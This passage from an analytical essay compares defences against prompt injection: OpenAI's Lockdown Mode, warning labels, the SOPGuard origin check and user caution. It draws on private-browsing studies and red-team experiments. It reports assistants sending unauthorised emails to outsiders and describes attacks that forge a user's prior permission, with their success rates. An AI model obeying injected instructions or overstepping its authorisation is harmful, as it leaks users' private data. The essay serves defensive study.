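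Using one label in three products could help people who think an assistant has the same safeguards everywhere. Someone who sees the label on Codex's internet access but never in an ordinary chat has a reason to think the two differ. But people may also conclude that anything without a label is safe, even though the labels cover network features and an injection can also arrive in a file the user uploads.

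Neither the announcement nor the help page includes a test of whether the label changes what people understand or choose. OpenAI could run one by showing the label to a random half of new Codex users, counting how many in each half turn on internet access, and asking both halves what could go wrong. The test would add to the little direct evidence on the link between users' beliefs and the access they grant.

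### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Willison (2026) calls the conditions for data theft a "lethal trifecta": the assistant can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful, and Lockdown Mode restricts it.

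OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists the changes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT cannot fetch them from the web and may not show them in answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Cannot use the network |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
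| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |

If a user uploads a CV with a hidden instruction to send details from the conversation to an attacker, the model may well obey it. But to deliver the details, ChatGPT has to contact the attacker's server, for instance by opening a web address that contains them. Fetching an image also contacts a server, which is presumably why images are on the list. With Lockdown Mode on, browsing uses OpenAI's stored copies, so the request never reaches the attacker. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so it holds even if the attacker has fooled the model.

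Lockdown Mode does not stop the injection itself, so the instruction in the CV could still make ChatGPT recommend the wrong candidate. Its protection against theft is also imperfect. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found a bypass, which OpenAI then fixed.

OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations such as large companies, universities and healthcare providers. In June the company began rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Personal users turn it on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. In larger workspaces, administrators choose who gets the mode and which connected apps they keep. The mode does not automatically disable every app in these workspaces, so its protection depends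 partly on these choices.

Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex. A person who turns it on in ChatGPT and then opens Codex may reasonably think that OpenAI has locked down their account, but the coding agent can still go online if they have allowed it to. Codex's internet access has a warning label but no lockdown, so a user who knows about only one of the two measures could easily misjudge what protects them.

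People also have to decide whether they need the mode, and OpenAI's descriptions of the risk have changed. In February, the company said that most users did not need it. In an earlier version of its help page, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". On the current page, OpenAI calls it a known security risk. Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

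These statements are compatible. Most users may not need Lockdown Mode because attacks are rare, even if the default protections would often fail against a skilled attacker. But someone who reads only that the mode is unnecessary could easily conclude that ChatGPT resists attacks well.

### What happened with private browsing

Private browsing is also an optional mode whose name suggests more protection than it provides. It stops the browser from keeping history and cookies on the device after the session ends. It does not hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers, although many people think it does.

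Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested whether browsers' own explanations correct these beliefs. They recruited 460 people in the United States through an online work platform and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each person saw one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve used the wording of real desktop and mobile browsers. The other was a deliberately vague control, which said the mode protects your privacy and keeps you safe.

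Participants then predicted what would happen to a man named Brian in 20 situations. For example, they predicted whether the items in his shopping cart would still be there after he closed a private window and opened a normal one. They could reread the explanation whenever they liked. The researchers scored the 14 situations in which the right answer did not depend on the browser or the context.

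People who saw the vague control explanation got 10.4 of the 14 right on average, compared with 11.1 for Chrome's current explanation and 11.3 for its previous one. Only these two did significantly better than the control. Three of the mobile versions averaged slightly lower than the control, at 9.9 to 10.1, though these differences could be due to chance.

Many false beliefs remained. The percentages below are for all participants, whichever explanation they saw.

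| False belief about private mode | Held by |
|---|---|
| Google will not save the searches of someone logged in to a Google account | 56.3% |
| Websites cannot estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
| An employer cannot track browsing on its own network | 37.0% |
| It gives better protection against viruses and other malware | 27.1% |
| An internet provider cannot track browsing | 22.0% |

Many participants knew that the browser would not keep a history, but wrongly assumed that Google would not keep one either. A person who assumes that Lockdown Mode covers Codex would be making the same kind of error, extending a true belief about one product to another.

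The study had only about 35 people per explanation, too few to show which wording works best. Chrome's explanations say who can still see the user's activity, but that may not be why they did better. The desktop explanations from Brave and Firefox also mention employers and internet providers, and they were not clearly better than the control. Safari's mobile version mentions neither and came close to a significant improvement. Firefox's explanation made people significantly more confident in their answers without significantly improving the answers.

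The experiment may underestimate how much a newcomer can learn from an explanation. Nearly all participants used Chrome, and 80.4% used private browsing on a computer at least sometimes, so many had probably seen a real explanation before, which would have helped even those shown the vague explanation. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues told participants to read the text carefully, which people opening a private window may not do. The study measured beliefs, so it does not show whether better explanations would have changed anyone's behaviour.

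*Away From Prying Eyes* recorded behaviour directly and found private browsing in only 4% of 167,128 browsing sessions, which suggests that people switch to it for particular tasks. This makes sense for private browsing because people know when they are about to search for something embarrassing, but they don't know when a document contains an injection. Lockdown Mode is better suited to this problem because it stays on until the user turns it off, though a personal user still has to turn it on first.

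### What the advice assumes about the assistant

Developers' advice depends on how they picture the assistant. In its guide for users, OpenAI likens prompt injection to phishing and treats the user as something like a supervisor, who limits the assistant's access, gives it narrow instructions and checks its important actions. OpenAI also mentions Watch Mode, a control meant to keep the user involved while ChatGPT's agent works, and acknowledges that following the advice may not prevent every attack.

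OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), written for people who build agents, instead compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the company caps how much any worker can refund, which limits the loss even when nobody spots the lie.

The same post gives an example of why careful instructions may not be enough. In 2025, security researchers reported an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking work email about a restructuring. In testing, it succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process. This request named a topic and a purpose, so it was much narrower than the open-ended instructions that OpenAI warns against, and a user could easily believe they had followed the advice. But it also told ChatGPT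 to check every relevant source, which could include the attacker's email.

Willison advises against giving an assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. Users who follow this advice don't need to recognise an attack, but they do need to notice that an email account provides all three, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Someone who thinks of email as a single connected app could miss this.

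When OpenAI launched Atlas, its head of security described the company's defence in depth, meaning several layers of partial protection. Willison worried that this could create a false sense of security, because someone will eventually succeed if an attack remains possible.

Some security advice is written for experts. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes Developer Mode, which connects ChatGPT to custom apps that can read and change data, as a feature for developers who know how to configure and test them safely. In company workspaces, only owners and administrators can add such an app, and OpenAI tells administrators to monitor for prompt injection. Ordinary employees then link their own accounts to an app that someone else has judged to be safe. It seems sensible not to make employees assess the app themselves, but they may not know that it needed to be assessed.

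Training could give people a more accurate understanding than a page of tips could, but there is little evidence for this so far. Most HAT-Lab participants who had noticed a staged attack said they would be more careful, but the study did not check whether they were.

### The case for relying on careful users

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the strongest reason to think that software will never remove the need for care. They reject the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, because many legitimate emails contain instructions and many attacks don't. For example, whether an email requesting a travel refund is legitimate might depend on whether the head of department really approved it, as the email claims.

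Their argument compares two situations. In one, the head of department has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has made up the approval and written an identical email. If the agent has no way to check, it sees exactly the same thing in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p, in both:

chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

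An agent that pays 90% of the time, whether or not the request is genuine, pays 90% of attackers and refuses 10% of genuine requests. Making it stricter reduces the share of attackers it pays, but increases the share of genuine requests it refuses by the same amount.

The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge they haven't shown that such a pair always exists. An agent that could look up the approval in the company's records would avoid the dilemma for refunds. They also claim that attackers will always find something an agent can't check, which is plausible but unproven.

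One experiment tested an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did not have the user's permission to send anything. A second copy of the same model wrote the attacking emails and revised them after each failure. The revised emails got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised ones. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best of these emails also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt and make up to 45 attempts per case, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

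Filters did not help much with this kind of attack. Two of Meta's classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical ones that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

None of this shows that the responsibility should fall on users, and the paper proposes technical measures, such as better training and systems that check claims. But users often know things the agent cannot find out. In the attack with the invented message, for example, the user would know immediately that they never wrote it.

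Users can also state their limits in advance. In another experiment, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email to the assistant and asked it to do an internal job that the user had authorised and to send the outsider a reply that the user had not authorised. The table shows how often the assistant wrote to the outsider, depending on whether the user had said that outside communication needed their approval.

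| Model | No stated limit | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

This is good evidence that what a user says can change what an agent does. People may be more likely to state a limit if they think an assistant might overstep than if they trust its judgement. This experiment had no attacker, though, and an attacker could try to forge the user's approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also note that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language, and that an agent with very strict limits may refuse useful work.

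### The case for safety that doesn't depend on beliefs

The opposing view is that a safeguard should work for people who have never heard of prompt injection. Ordinary browsers already do this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another, even if the user doesn't know the policy exists. Wang, Chen and colleagues showed that agents in Atlas, Comet and other browsers could carry private data from one site to another. They then built SOPGuard, a version of the policy for agents, and added it to BrowserOS.

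SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which labelled material it used, and the result inherits those labels. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard makes a comparison:

pause if any origin label on the text ≠ the origin of the page receiving it

Suppose the agent has read a bank statement, and a Reddit comment contains an instruction to post the account number. The number has the bank's label, which doesn't match Reddit, so SOPGuard stops the agent and shows a pop-up naming the two sites. The user can approve or deny the action.

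Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked bank details to a Reddit page in 65% of runs when the attacker had used the same model to refine the injection. SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero throughout the main tests and also stopped the accidental leaks from embedded pages. With it, BrowserOS did about as well on ordinary tasks and took 2% to 6% longer.

Five programs that try to detect injected text on a page were much less reliable than SOPGuard. One missed no more than 1% of the malicious pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Another missed every malicious page on two of the five sites. SOPGuard only has to recognise that data is about to move between sites, not that an attack is happening.

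However, SOPGuard relies on the model to work out where new text came from, and an injection can try to mislead it about that. Attacks designed to do this succeeded only slightly more often, and those refined by a model needed many more attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may be possible and that weaker models label text less accurately. The extra work also makes the agent more expensive to run.

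The rule also has a gap in email. If a message in the inbox tells the agent to forward another message, the instruction, the private data and the page the agent types into all come from the mail site. Their labels match, so SOPGuard would not pause.

### What each side can say in reply

SOPGuard still ends by asking the user, so its protection depends partly on the user being careful. The paper counts a transfer as a violation only if the user has not approved it, so a theft that the user approves would not count. The finding of zero violations therefore shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers in the tests, but not that real users would have kept their data.

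In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw only a short description. If people approved SOPGuard's pop-ups at that rate, an attack that always worked on an unprotected browser would still succeed 55% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be lower because a pop-up about sending bank data to Reddit should look alarming.

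Many of the pop-ups would be false alarms. For example, someone who asks an agent to find a free weekend in their calendar and put the dates in an email would see one if the calendar and the email were on different sites. The tests measured completed tasks and running time, not how many pop-ups people would see in a normal week. If there were many, people would probably approve them out of habit.

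Supporters of built-in safeguards can reply that users can answer a specific question much more easily than they can follow a general request to be careful. A user does not have to understand prompt injection to know whether they want their bank details posted on Reddit. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

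They can also argue that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof applies to people. A user who sees only the refund email knows no more than the agent does about whether the approval is real. Asking the user helps when the user has the missing fact or can easily find it, but otherwise the user just makes the mistake instead of the agent.

The strongest objection to built-in safeguards is that they limit what users can do. Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode, which may be the reasons someone pays for ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of security, quoted by Willison, accepts that the mode reduces what ChatGPT can do and says this is worthwhile for people at higher risk. SOPGuard disrupts much less work because it blocks only certain transfers, but it relies on the model to identify where each piece of text came from. Lockdown Mode doesn't rely on this, so an attacker has less to manipulate.

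Much of the disagreement is therefore about defaults. An administrator can assign Lockdown Mode to an employee who has never heard of prompt injection, and the employee's beliefs then matter much less. Someone with a personal account has to learn that the mode exists, decide that the risk justifies losing agent mode, and remember that it does not cover Codex.
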